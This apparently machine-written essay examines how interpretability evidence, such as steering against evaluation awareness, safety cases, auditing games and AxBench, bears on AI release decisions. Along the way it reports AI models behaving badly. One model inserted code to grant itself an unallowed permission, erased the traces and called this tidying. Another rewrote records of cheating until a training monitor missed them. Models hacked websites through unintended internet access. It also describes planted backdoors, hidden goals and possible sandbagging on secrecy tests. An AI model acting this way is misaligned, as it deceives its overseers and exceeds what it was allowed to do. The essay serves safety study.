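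A clean result from a weaker test is still useful, since it lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to 7.6%. It would give no reassurance only if the test flagged faulty models no more often than sound ones, which here means 5% of the time. If every faulty model recognised the test and passed, a clean result would raise the chance of a fault to 10.5%, because the test would flag some sound models but no faulty ones. A finding can also make a clean result more reassuring. If researchers showed that the test caught 95% of faults, a clean result would lower the chance of a fault to about 0.6%.

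Whether the change matters depends on the decision. A developer who releases a model only if the chance of a fault is below 3% would release this one at 2.3% and hold it back at 5.0%, while a developer with a limit of 10% would release it in both cases.

In practice, nobody knows how many natural faults a safety test catches. Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that its perfect score depended partly on recognising the test, but did not show what share of dangerous models would have passed. Developers can estimate a catch rate by planting faults. Anthropic has run four exercises that applied its auditing process to deliberately misaligned models. The audits succeeded in the first three but missed the model in the latest. If each exercise counts as one trial, three successes in four are compatible with a true catch rate from about 19% to 99%. With the example's other numbers, the chance of a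 fault after a clean result would then be between less than 0.1% and 8.6%. Even that range assumes that planted faults are as hard to find as natural ones.

### Assumptions in a safety case

Developers may present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. They rarely put all of it into one equation. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and other industries now use it for healthcare, high-rise buildings and cars with machine-learning components. Developers divide the main claim into smaller claims until each one can rest on evidence, such as a test result. Assumptions connect the evidence to the claims, and indirect findings usually support or undermine these assumptions.

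*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes three arguments a developer can make about a frontier model (one of the most advanced general-purpose systems). Evidence from the model's internals could affect each argument.

- An inability argument claims that the model can't cause the harm. It assumes that the model did its best when people tested its abilities, so internal signs that it was holding back would undermine the argument.
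- A control argument claims that the model could cause harm but that safeguards would stop it. If the safeguard is a monitor that reads the chain of thought, the argument assumes that a harmful plan would show up there. Circuit tracing has shown that written reasoning can hide the real source of an answer.
- A trustworthiness argument claims that the model could cause harm but won't. It usually assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in real use, which is the assumption that the work on Sonnet 4.5 called into question.

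Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a step in a safety case a defeater. In a safety case for Sonnet 4.5, the steering results would be a defeater for the step from "the model took no harmful action in 100 test scenarios" to "the model will take no harmful action in use". The first statement would still be true. The developer could add evidence from real use, limit the claim to a setting where mistakes do little damage, or accept more doubt about the conclusion.

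Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that people can now produce a polished safety case without understanding the system. Developers are under pressure to release models quickly, and AI can write documents that look coherent even if no one has followed the argument. Barrett and colleagues want each case to include a separate justification that its writers understand enough. The argument must be coherent and based on facts, and two further requirements are particularly relevant to indirect findings.

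The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls simplifications "felicitous falsehoods" when they are untrue but true enough for their purpose. "The model behaves in tests as it does in use" can be one. In the worked example, it would be true enough if the model's recognising the test lowered the catch rate from 80% to 78%, since the chance of a fault would rise only from 2.3% to 2.5%. If the catch rate fell to 30%, the chance of a fault would be too high for the simplification to be true enough, at least for a developer with a 3% limit.

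The other requirement is that the case should agree well enough with outside sources or explain why it doesn't, so a developer could not ignore a relevant finding just because it came from someone else's model. The developer would have to argue that the finding didn't apply, which amounts to defending a number lower than the 50% in the example.

Barrett and colleagues also want evidence that the decision-maker understands the case. The decision-maker should be able to explain it, reason with it, predict what would follow from a change, challenge it and revise it. They should also list anything they don't understand. For example, an executive might have to say how the decision would change if the main test caught only a third of dangerous models.

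They tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI coding agent to write software for robots working alongside people. The main risk was scheming by the agent. In their experience, looking for weak assumptions improved the design of the system as well as the argument for it. But they were applying their own method to an invented company, and they haven't yet tried the questions they wrote for decision-makers with any decision-makers. They also found that companies buying AI models would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which frontier developers don't provide to customers. Without one, a buyer may not know which assumptions a new finding has weakened.

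### The weight developers give to evidence from internals

Anthropic's practice is comparatively easy to follow because it has published a series of risk reports. The first, *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), assessed the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4. It was a trial run, because the model was not capable enough for the report to matter to a decision under Anthropic's policy.

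In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 as very low but not negligible. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report and described an alignment assessment based on interpretability investigations, along with simulated scenarios, monitoring of trial use and testing by outsiders.

The April report on Mythos Preview shows most clearly how much each source of evidence counts. Anthropic divides the risk into the chance that the model would attempt something harmful and the chance that the attempt would succeed. Evidence from the model's internals mainly affects the first. Anthropic is also reassured by the "limited amount" of interpretability work it has done on recent models, but this comes after a longer argument from its experience of using those models. For each of six paths to harm, such as planting security holes in code or sabotaging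 safety research, it lists factors that reduce the risk, none of which is an interpretability result. Findings from the model's internals contribute only to a general judgement that the model probably has no tendency to attempt such things. Anthropic rates this judgement as moderate support for low risk on most of the paths.

Anthropic's main defence against evaluation awareness is data from trial use inside the company, where employees give the model real work. This data is less varied than test data and may not include extreme situations, so Anthropic relies on audits for those. Steering had limited effects on deception and power-seeking in Mythos Preview, which Anthropic treats as "some evidence" that the audits aren't missing misbehaviour that would appear only in realistic conditions. But Anthropic has no direct evidence that steering would reliably detect such misbehaviour, and it didn't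 apply steering in its most realistic audits, which give the model real software tools and sometimes copies of Anthropic's own code.

This modest weight seems right. The steering result concerns the model in question and addresses a known weakness of the tests, so ignoring it would be wrong. But in terms of the worked example, it is a clean result from a second test whose catch rate Anthropic doesn't know.

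Anthropic relies much more on the claim that its models are bad at hiding things. When an assessment finds no hidden tendency to do harm, there may be none, the model may have concealed it, or the assessment may never have created the conditions that would reveal it. Anthropic considers concealment unlikely because Mythos Preview did badly on tests of secrecy. In SHADE-Arena, for example, the model completed its secret task undetected in about 3.8% of attempts that included long written reasoning, compared with about 0% for previous models. It also failed to keep a password secret over long conversations. A model with something to hide might do badly on these tests on purpose, which Anthropic thinks is unlikely but can't rule out.

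The next report, dated 14 August according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, turned this reasoning into a formal argument. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains that the argument's first and most important claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Many of the other claims rely on the absence of observed misbehaviour as evidence that there is none. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges that many of them would fail if the first claim were false.

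thezvi accepts the claim for now but points out that the supporting evidence comes from evaluations, which a covert model might recognise. He takes some reassurance from results with NLAs, an interpretability technique. This may be where evidence from internals could count most. If researchers could show that a model was genuinely trying on the secrecy tests, they would strengthen an assumption that supports much of the argument, even though they would not have shown that the model was aligned.

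He also doubts that Anthropic would notice misbehaviour as reliably as its argument requires. In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only through a large review prompted by events at OpenAI.

Anthropic's overall risk rating in April was very low, but higher than for earlier models. In August, thezvi reports, Anthropic concluded that its claims would support "very low" for the paths to harm it had considered, but chose "low" because it had become more uncertain. The reasoning is similar to that behind the change from 2.3% to 5.0% in the worked example, where the developer has learned nothing bad about the model but has more doubt about the evidence. However, Anthropic does not attribute its change to an interpretability finding.

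### Whether internal checks and behavioural tests fail separately

Nanda argues for interpretability as one tool among several, assuming that checks on a model's internals and behavioural tests miss different faults. Anthropic likewise describes its sources of evidence as "often independent". A second check adds much less if it misses the same faults as the first.

Suppose that the developer in the worked example also examines the model's internals, using a method that catches half of all faulty models and gives false alarms on 5% of sound ones. These numbers are illustrative too. For a faulty model, the chance that both checks miss the fault is:

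$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{test misses}) \times P(\text{internal check misses} \mid \text{test misses})$$

The behavioural test, at its original catch rate of 80%, passed 20 faulty models out of 1,000. If the two checks' errors are independent, the internal check misses half of those 20, leaving 10 faulty models and about 812 sound ones. Two clean results then reduce the chance of a fault to 1.2%. But the internal check might catch only faults that the test also catches. All 20 faulty models would then pass both, and the chance of a fault would be 2.4%, no better than after the test alone. The internal check catches half of all faulty models in both cases, so a developer can't judge from its overall accuracy how much it adds to the test.

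There is reason to expect internal checks to be partly independent of other checks, because a model's activations can contain information that it leaves out of its answers. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes an incident in which Mythos Preview inserted code to give itself a permission it wasn't supposed to have, then removed the traces and described the removal as innocent tidying. Researchers found internal representations related to "strategic manipulation" and "concealment". Someone relying on the model's comment would have been misled, although the inserted code was visible evidence of misbehaviour. One incident doesn't show how often internal checks catch what other checks miss.

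The failed audit in Anthropic's latest exercise shows how different methods can compensate for each other. Anthropic had trained the model to put bugs into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same external memory file. The audit never brought out this behaviour, but Anthropic reports that its monitoring of model use could detect it, and that its training monitors could detect the data used to create it. None of these checks needed to be reliable alone. The checks helped here by covering different situations and data, not by differing in whether they examined internals.

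A common reason checks fail together is that they cover the same situations, as happens when researchers run an internal check only on the transcripts from a behavioural test. A mechanism that becomes active only with a particular memory file may leave no sign in the activations when that file is absent, so reading them would add little, however good the tool. Researchers could reduce this problem by examining the model during real work, or by searching its weights for mechanisms that none of their prompts activate, which is much harder.

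The errors can also be related because researchers built one check from the other. A probe trained on examples that a behavioural test labelled as deceptive may share the test's blind spots. AI judges can share blind spots too. Anthropic uses Claude models extensively to monitor and score other Claude models, so it looked for signs of collusion. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, some chosen without using the models' scores, and found few important misses and no sign of deliberate tampering. But two judges from the same family can overlook the same thing without colluding, so if one Claude model interprets the activations and another grades the behaviour, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated judges.

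Training can remove a check's independence. If a developer penalises a model whenever a probe detects deception, the model may learn to deceive in a way the probe can't detect. Anthropic says it doesn't train its models against monitors that read activations. It also tries to keep its audits and monitoring separate from the data it uses to repair faults. When an audit reveals a problem, researchers build a simple test that reproduces it and repair the model with different data, so that the audit remains a fair check.

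This separation is incomplete, because a developer who keeps repairing a model until it passes every check is selecting for models that pass, even without training on the checks directly. In an experiment that put stronger pressure on Anthropic's training monitor, Mythos Preview rewrote records of cheating to make them harder to detect. With one attempt at each, it never got the monitor to rate the cheating below the level that Anthropic treats as a severe issue. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, it succeeded for about 40% of the types of cheating tested. Anthropic considers the second condition unrealistic because it doesn't train against this monitor. The monitor reads text, so these numbers don't apply to probes, but a probe could face the same kind of pressure.

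Safeguards can even interfere with one another. In the same set of tests, an inoculation prompt meant to prevent broad misalignment described one kind of cheating as permissible, so the monitor failed to flag it.

A highly capable deceptive model is the most serious threat to the independence of the two checks, because it might detect that it is being examined and change both its answers and its internal reasoning. Both checks would then fail for the same reason, when a developer most needs them to be independent. Evidence from simpler faults can't rule this out, because a model with a trained habit wouldn't be expected to change both together to avoid detection.

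Developers could still measure how independent internal checks are from behavioural tests, for the faults they know how to plant. They would run both on the same set of faulty models, identify the faults that the behavioural tests missed, and report what share of those the internal checks caught. An internal check that caught only 20% of all faults could be worth having if the behavioural tests had missed most of that 20%.

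## Tracing which decisions the findings changed

Evidence from a model's internals may deserve some weight in a decision even if it didn't change the outcome. For example, Anthropic lists interpretability among its sources of evidence about risk, but it might have given its models the same ratings without that evidence. To show that interpretability changed a decision, someone has to work out what people would have decided without it.

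Orgad and colleagues define an action as a decision that people make in response to an interpretability finding and would not have made otherwise. The decision must also serve a purpose outside interpretability, such as making a model safer, so a finding that leads only to another interpretability paper hasn't produced an action.

A decision can follow a finding without being changed by it. Anthropic withheld Claude Haiku 4.5's full test results soon after its work on Sonnet 4.5, but Haiku's remarks about being tested were enough reason to withhold them.

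### The value of a changed decision

A finding's counterfactual contribution is the value of the decision people made with it, minus the value of the best decision available to them without it:

$$C = V(d_{\text{with}}) - V(d_{\text{without}})$$

In the earlier worked example, a finding about the safety test raised the developer's estimate of the chance of a hidden fault from 2.3% to 7.6%. Suppose that releasing a sound model has a value of 1, releasing a faulty one has a value of −20, and holding the model back has a value of 0. (These numbers are illustrative too.) At 2.3%, releasing the model has an expected value of about 0.52, so the developer would release it. At 7.6%, the expected value is about −0.59, so the developer would hold it back.

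If the finding is correct, it contributes 0 − (−0.59), or 0.59. If it is wrong and the test was as good as the developer first thought, it contributes −0.52, because the developer has given up a release worth 0.52. If the developer would have held the model back anyway because of something the model wrote during testing, the finding contributes zero even though it is true.

Without a finding, people may not make the best decision available to them. Perhaps the developer could have discovered the same weakness with a more realistic test but hadn't thought to run one. The finding still produced an action under Orgad and colleagues' definition, because the developer would otherwise have released the model, but it contributed little under the formula, because an easier method would have led to the same decision. The formula's stricter comparison is better for judging whether interpretability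 was needed, while the definition's looser one is better for describing what happened.

Decision theorists use a similar quantity to estimate the value of information before anyone has it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) applies it to explanations of AI models. The quantity is how much better a result an ideal decision-maker, who knows how likely each outcome is, can expect with the explanation than without it. It is never negative, because an ideal decision-maker can ignore useless information. Real people can be misled, so the paper separately defines a "behavioral value", the effect of giving people an explanation on the quality of their decisions.

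Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found that explanations did not significantly improve them. They also prove that an explanation computed entirely from a model's input and prediction adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has both. Such an explanation is useful only because people miss things in the information they have. The same finding could therefore be very useful to one company and useless to another that had already spotted the problem.

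### Concreteness and validation

Few people publish what they would have done without a finding, so it is hard to trace which decisions the finding changed. Orgad and colleagues offer two scales that are easier to apply, because readers can rate a piece of research by reading it. Concreteness is how precisely the research specifies an action, from a remark that the results "could inform safety research" to instructions complete enough to carry out. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action achieves something useful outside interpretability.

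Orgad and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Mor Geva and colleagues as an example of a finding low on both scales. Geva and colleagues proposed that certain layers of a transformer work like a lookup table, in which patterns in the text act as keys that retrieve stored information. This was a new way to think about the network, but it came with no particular action to test. Orgad and colleagues place Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 4.5 high on both scales because the researchers specified the steering exactly and measured its effects.

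According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026), a companion post to Orgad and colleagues' paper, most existing research is low on both scales. Such research can still be useful, because a vague idea can lead to a precise one later. Geva's lookup table encouraged other researchers to locate particular facts in a model and edit them there. Barez and colleagues describe how one such method, ROME, could repair a model that reveals a password whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. The researcher adds noise to the prompt until the model loses the password, then restores the original activations one layer at a time. The researcher assumes that the layer that does most to bring the password back stores the association, and slightly changes its weights so that the model ends its answer instead.

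ROME is high on both scales, yet Barez and colleagues report that early editing methods like it substantially damaged models' other abilities. Later methods have largely reduced this damage. A test can therefore show that an action works for its intended purpose but miss its harmful side effects, which would belong in $V$.

Neither scale measures whether anyone took the action, or whether they would have taken it without the finding. Retraining a misaligned model on secure code is a very concrete and well-tested remedy, but a developer could have tried it without knowing about persona features. The scales help identify research that could change a decision, but showing that it did requires evidence about the people who made the decision.

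### Citations and opinions in language research

*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) is probably the fullest attempt to gather such evidence. The researchers studied how work on "interpretability and analysis" had influenced the rest of natural language processing, the field that develops language software. They started with all 9,248 papers from the field's two leading conferences, ACL and EMNLP, between 2018 and 2023. They then added every paper that these cited or that cited them, which produced a network of 185,384 papers.

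Of the original papers, 477 came from conference tracks on interpretability and analysis. For papers from elsewhere, Mosbach and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the track from the title and abstract. On papers they had labelled by hand, it produced no false positives but found only 42% of the interpretability papers. They therefore repeated the main comparison using only papers whose track they knew. Of 2,283 citations to interpretability papers, 63% came from other tracks. Interpretability papers were also more likely to link otherwise distant parts of the citation network than papers on any other topic except large language models.

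Citations show that people outside the field know about the research, but those people may be citing it only as background. Mosbach and colleagues therefore also surveyed 138 researchers and practitioners in spring 2024, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability.

| Influence on the respondent's own work | Works on interpretability | Works on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Gave them research ideas | 91% | 60% |
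| Changed their picture of what models can and can't do | 77% | 65% |
| Helped them explain their own results | 64% | 59% |

Most respondents to the survey thought that progress over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability, but not impossible. The question was counterfactual, but very broad. People who worked on interpretability, or read a lot of it, gave it less credit for progress than outsiders did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that insiders may be better informed, or that outsiders may see only the best papers.

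Of the survey's respondents, 72% considered interpretability very important for research on bias, and 63% said the same for reasoning. But 31% said it was not important at all for engineering large language models, the highest share for any of the five areas in the survey.

To find out what form the influence took, two of the researchers labelled the themes of several hundred papers by hand. The largest group was 456 papers from outside interpretability. The citation database had automatically labelled these as highly influenced by one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. Over a third of them proposed new methods, which Mosbach and colleagues see as a counterexample to the claim that interpretability never leads to better models.

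This study is a weaker counterexample than its figures make it appear. The researchers chose the papers for their link to interpretability, so the one-third figure doesn't apply to all research that cites it. They also read only titles and abstracts, which seldom explain where a method came from or what its inventors would have tried otherwise. Their definition of interpretability and analysis is broad enough to include studies of behaviour alone. One of their examples is that new methods for reducing bias often cite collections of test questions about stereotypes, which people can use without looking inside a network.

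The 50 most-cited papers from outside the field are a harder test. The database labelled 22 of them as highly influenced by some interpretability paper and 28 as influenced by none. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that the most influential work acknowledges interpretability findings but probably isn't driven by them. They use the same label to support their optimism about the 456 papers, so their caution about these 50 rests on judgement as much as on the count.

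Orgad and colleagues, including Mosbach and Geva from the earlier study, later summarised its results more bleakly, as showing mainly conceptual influence. Both descriptions fit the data. Many researchers said that interpretability had changed how they thought about models, and that change may affect later decisions without showing up in citation counts.

### Decisions that leave no citation

Much of the research that matters for alignment falls outside the study. Mosbach and colleagues left out the main machine-learning conferences, the Alignment Forum and company websites, where many findings about model internals first appear. Some respondents named work from these places, but only 21 of the 138 listed safety among their research areas, and only one was a practitioner who did no research. The survey also ended in June 2024, before OpenAI found the persona features and Anthropic audited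 Sonnet 4.5.

A larger gap is the decisions that nobody publishes. If a company abandons a training method because a probe suggests the method teaches models to hide things, the company may have no reason to publish the decision and may prefer that rivals don't know. The published record would then omit the decision, even though it would count as an action and possibly a very valuable one. But companies also have reasons to advertise cases where their safety research seemed to help, so the published cases could overstate its usual contribution. Without access to the unpublished decisions, outsiders can't tell which bias is larger.

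Negative results are especially easy to miss. Suppose researchers find that a proposed monitor responds to the style of a text and not to deception, and a developer cancels plans to rely on it. The finding has prevented a mistake, but no monitor is deployed and nobody writes a paper about it. Anthropic fellows stopped looking for persona features once they learned of OpenAI's work. This is a rare case where we can see that a finding ended a project, and only because the fellows wrote up what they had. It wouldn't count as an action under Orgad and colleagues' definition, since the project was interpretability research.

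Mosbach and colleagues also exclude effects on policy and on users' trust. Officials can act on a finding they heard about in a meeting, or cite one to support a plan they had already chosen. Interviews with the people involved might distinguish these cases, though people often remember their reasons as better than they were.

There seems to be no comparable study of interpretability's influence on alignment, or at least none that is easy to find. The closest work from 2026 measures other things. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classifies 2,182 papers on AI safety published between 2020 and 2025. Interpretability is the largest topic, with 761 papers (34.9%). But this counts what researchers produced, and a topic can grow because it is interesting or easy to publish on. Only about 17 of the safety papers (0.8%) draw on deployed systems, and about 9 (0.4%) audit one. Reading more papers of this kind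 will therefore reveal little about what findings changed in practice.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a plan to check at least 30 alignment papers, some of them on interpretability, for five signs of careful research practice. Two people will code each paper under rules registered in advance. The plan doesn't cover whether findings influenced decisions, but the same procedure would suit a study that did, because claims about influence are easy to interpret generously.

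Orgad and colleagues' examples show the need for such rules. They write that the discovery of induction heads directly influenced the design of Mamba, but the Mamba paper shows an influence only on how its designers tested the model. A coder applying a strict rule would look for some sign that the designers had considered another design and changed their minds.

### Potts's reply

In August 2025, Potts answered the complaint that interpretability has contributed little to progress in AI, first by listing cases where it had contributed. In 2013, for instance, Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to see what the parts of an image network respond to, and used it to find a classifier that set a new standard on ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark. Potts thinks the list of such examples could be very long.

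A list like this refutes the claim that interpretability has never improved a model. It can't show how often interpretability does so, because it leaves out the research that produced no improvement. It also can't show what would have happened without the interpretability research. Zeiler and Fergus might have found their classifier by trial and error, as many designers do, though it would probably have taken them longer.

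In his second, more ambitious reply, Potts argues that all major innovations come from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave, and that this analysis is interpretability even when it is informal. His example is how transformers represent word order. Researchers studied the weaknesses of the original scheme and replaced it with others that helped models handle much longer texts.

Under a definition this broad, interpretability is almost certain to have been useful. Potts uses a narrower definition when he turns to safety and discusses an episode in which GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, traced it through what he calls "free-form analysis", and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Potts doesn't count this as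 a success for interpretability, because people didn't discover the problem or work out the repair by studying the model's internals. But he had counted informal analysis as interpretability when he credited interpretability with progress in capabilities.

Under the narrower definition, his defence is more modest and more believable. He argues that studying networks' internals has sometimes helped people build better ones, but in August 2025 he still had no comparable story about safety. He also asked himself what he would do if his livelihood depended on judging the risk from a model. He would rely mainly on large teams trying to provoke bad behaviour, while investing in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail.

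The audit of Sonnet 4.5 came soon afterwards, and Nanda presents it as a case study of the impact interpretability can have. The clearest decision it changed is Anthropic's choice to repeat the steering experiment on later models. Anthropic did this because of the earlier result, could not have done it without the technique, and uses the experiment to assess safety, so it meets Orgad and colleagues' definition. It is much less clear that the results have changed any decision about releasing a model. The audit is good evidence that interpretability can change how a developer tests its models, but it doesn't yet show how much safer the models became.

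### Recording the alternative in advance

Most of these difficulties come from starting with a finding and searching for its effects years later. A developer could start with the decision instead. Before the people responsible for a release see any interpretability results, they could write down what they intend to do and why. They would then read the results and record whether their plan changed. Over many releases, this would show how often the results affected a decision, including decisions to cancel something.

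The record would still miss some influence, because earlier findings may already have shaped the first plan. For example, someone who has read about evaluation awareness will distrust a perfect score before seeing any new evidence. The record would also show only that a decision changed, but estimating $V$ would require knowing how the alternative would have turned out. To test whether interpretability results improve people's judgement, a developer could use models with planted faults, give the results to only some of the reviewers, and compare how often each group reaches the right verdict. This comparison would measure the behavioural value that Guo and colleagues define.

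A finding could improve a release decision and still have been a poor investment for the funder. A developer who already has the finding only needs to compare using it with deciding without it, but a funder also needs to consider whatever else the researchers could have done, such as building better behavioural tests. One respondent to the 2024 survey complained about being asked whether interpretability was useful rather than whether it was the best use of limited time and money. Barez and colleagues likewise want investors to estimate how much safety a large interpretability project would add compared with other uses of the same resources.

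Either comparison would take years to produce useful numbers. This is one reason *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends proxy tasks, which let researchers see within a single project whether their methods are helping.

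## Testing usefulness against simpler methods

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks and made proxy tasks central to its work. A proxy task is a measurable task where success would be evidence of progress towards a larger goal. The team had found that researchers could spend months on satisfying work without knowing whether it was helping.

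*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes a strategy that starts with a larger goal, called a North Star, such as being able to tell whether a model that seems misaligned really is. Such goals usually concern future models, so researchers need a substitute they can study now. They might look for a hidden goal that colleagues have deliberately given a model, try to stop emergent misalignment without changing the training data, or predict which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. Before starting, they ask whether success would make them believe they were closer to the North Star, because if it wouldn't, they need a different task.

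Researchers then try the simplest methods first. These include prompting, reading the chain of thought, probing, steering and prefilling, which means forcing a model to begin its answer with chosen words such as "My secret plan is". They develop something more complicated only if these fail. In the shutdown experiments, the team stopped after reading Gemini's reasoning and changing its instructions, because that answered the question. Each addition to a method brings another setting to tune and more places for bugs, but the team would still welcome a very complex method that did better on an important task.

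A proxy task can also mislead researchers. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test full of such admissions and still miss every strategic deception. The team therefore wants researchers to keep looking for ways the proxy task differs from the real problem.

The right test depends on what a project claims. If researchers claim to have a better method, they should compare it with simpler ones. If they claim to understand something, they should use their explanation to make a prediction that could fail.

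### What the work on sparse autoencoders measured

The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and now thinks it made serious tactical mistakes. It judged an autoencoder mainly by how well the model performed when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the original activations, given a fixed number of active features. The team found designs that improved this score but didn't know what the improvement meant. A perfect reconstruction would have been a great success, but nobody expected one, and nobody could say how small the error had to be for an autoencoder to be reliable enough for any particular use.

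The team learned much more from proxy tasks. Probes built from a few understandable features mostly did no better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data. The team had expected them to do better because they would respond to the concept itself and not to accidents of the training examples. In one partial exception, SAE features seemed better for detecting personal information, but they did worse when the data was only in English. Results on unlearning were also poor.

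Autoencoders were better at revealing things that nobody had thought to look for. Researchers used them to find that models represent whether they know facts about a particular person or thing, and to help extract a hidden goal. The team concluded that autoencoders are powerful for discovery, but that researchers who already know what they want to study should build a dataset for it. It gave autoencoders lower priority because their usefulness didn't justify the field's investment.

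Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 against evaluation awareness was a later test of the same idea. Autoencoder features did no better than directions computed from pairs of contrasting prompts, which take far less work to obtain. In 2024 the team would have predicted that autoencoders would make it easier to steer against such an abstract concept.

### Steering compared with prompting

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of this kind. It took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from the published labels of SAE features and tested each method on two tasks. In the steering task, the method had to make a model include the concept in its answer to an unrelated request. In the detection task, it had to recognise texts that contained the concept. The models were two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

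For steering, another language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it included the concept ($c$), followed the request ($i$) and read as fluent English ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero. An answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the request therefore scores zero. This matters because strong steering tends to produce such answers.

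For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept. The fine-tuning methods included LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and LoReFT, which trains small changes to the model's activations. Among the interpretability methods, "difference in means" computes a direction from average activations, the same way persona vectors are computed. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction for both tasks. A detection score of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect.

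| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its published label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature, chosen using labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
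| Counting words | – | 0.914 |

Prompting also improved most with the larger model. Its average steering score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the score for SAE features stayed near 0.17. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but these results don't suggest that steering will catch up with prompting as models grow.

Methods that use a model's internals did best at detection, by a small margin. Even a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, partly because language models wrote the test texts and tend to reuse the same words. A harder test might separate the methods more clearly.

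A method can detect a concept well and still steer badly. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering. Choosing SAE features with labelled examples raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but didn't make them better for steering. Researchers who find a direction that tracks deception therefore can't assume that subtracting it will make the model honest.

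Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor SAE result to the labels, which an automatic system had written and often described single words instead of broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen tested this explanation in *Steering LLMs?* (2026). They collected posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where people tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched each tag to the feature whose activity best predicted it, kept the 50 best matches that passed their filters, and steered the larger Gemma model with those features. On several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, but they still did worse than prompting.

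This is good evidence that bad labels had made the features look weaker than they are, but the comparison with LoRA is only rough. The LoRA score came from the original concepts, and the new ones may have been easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. Jørgensen and Hansen also selected the features that matched their labels best, so the result doesn't describe a typical feature. They regard steering as a kind of controlled damage to the model, more useful for research than for products.

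AxBench suggests that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because developers train models to follow instructions. That doesn't matter to someone who only wants a model to talk about baseball, and for them prompting is the sensible choice. Prompting's advantage may not carry over to alignment, where researchers often need to know what a model does when it has reason to distrust a prompt, such as one saying that it isn't being tested. AxBench contains no such cases, so it shows only that steering is a poor substitute for prompting when the model is willing to cooperate.

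### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group plants a flaw in a model and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. The game tests whether the investigators' methods help them understand an unfamiliar model. Their answer can be proved wrong, because the group that planted the flaw knows what it is.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025. They gave a model the objective of exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers, then trained it to conceal this. Three of four teams found the objective. This appears to be the trial that Amodei described, in which some teams used interpretability tools.

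Three of the four teams succeeded, but that doesn't show whether access to the model's internals made the difference. According to Google DeepMind's team, the investigators received a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so some of the solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. Investigators wouldn't have that clue if a model had developed a harmful aim by itself. With only four teams, even if every team with a particular tool succeeded and every team without it failed, the result could easily be due to chance, and the same people can't repeat the game once they know the answer.

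In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which can start afresh every time. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model either on conversations that showed it or on invented documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. The weaker method used examples of answers that revealed nothing, and the stronger one also penalised confessions. They made one model for each combination, 56 in all.

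The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and set its instructions, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the run succeeded if any of them matched. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Five of the extra tools used the model's internals, and the table gives their average effect. Two of these steered the model, one towards honesty and the other towards confessing. The other three were a sparse autoencoder, a method that reads words from a middle layer, and "activation oracles", which are models trained to describe activations in ordinary language.

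| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Training against confession | Effect of the tools on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Weaker | Almost none (about 34% either way) |
| Documents | Stronger | Down 3.5 percentage points |
| Conversations | Stronger | Down 3.8 percentage points |

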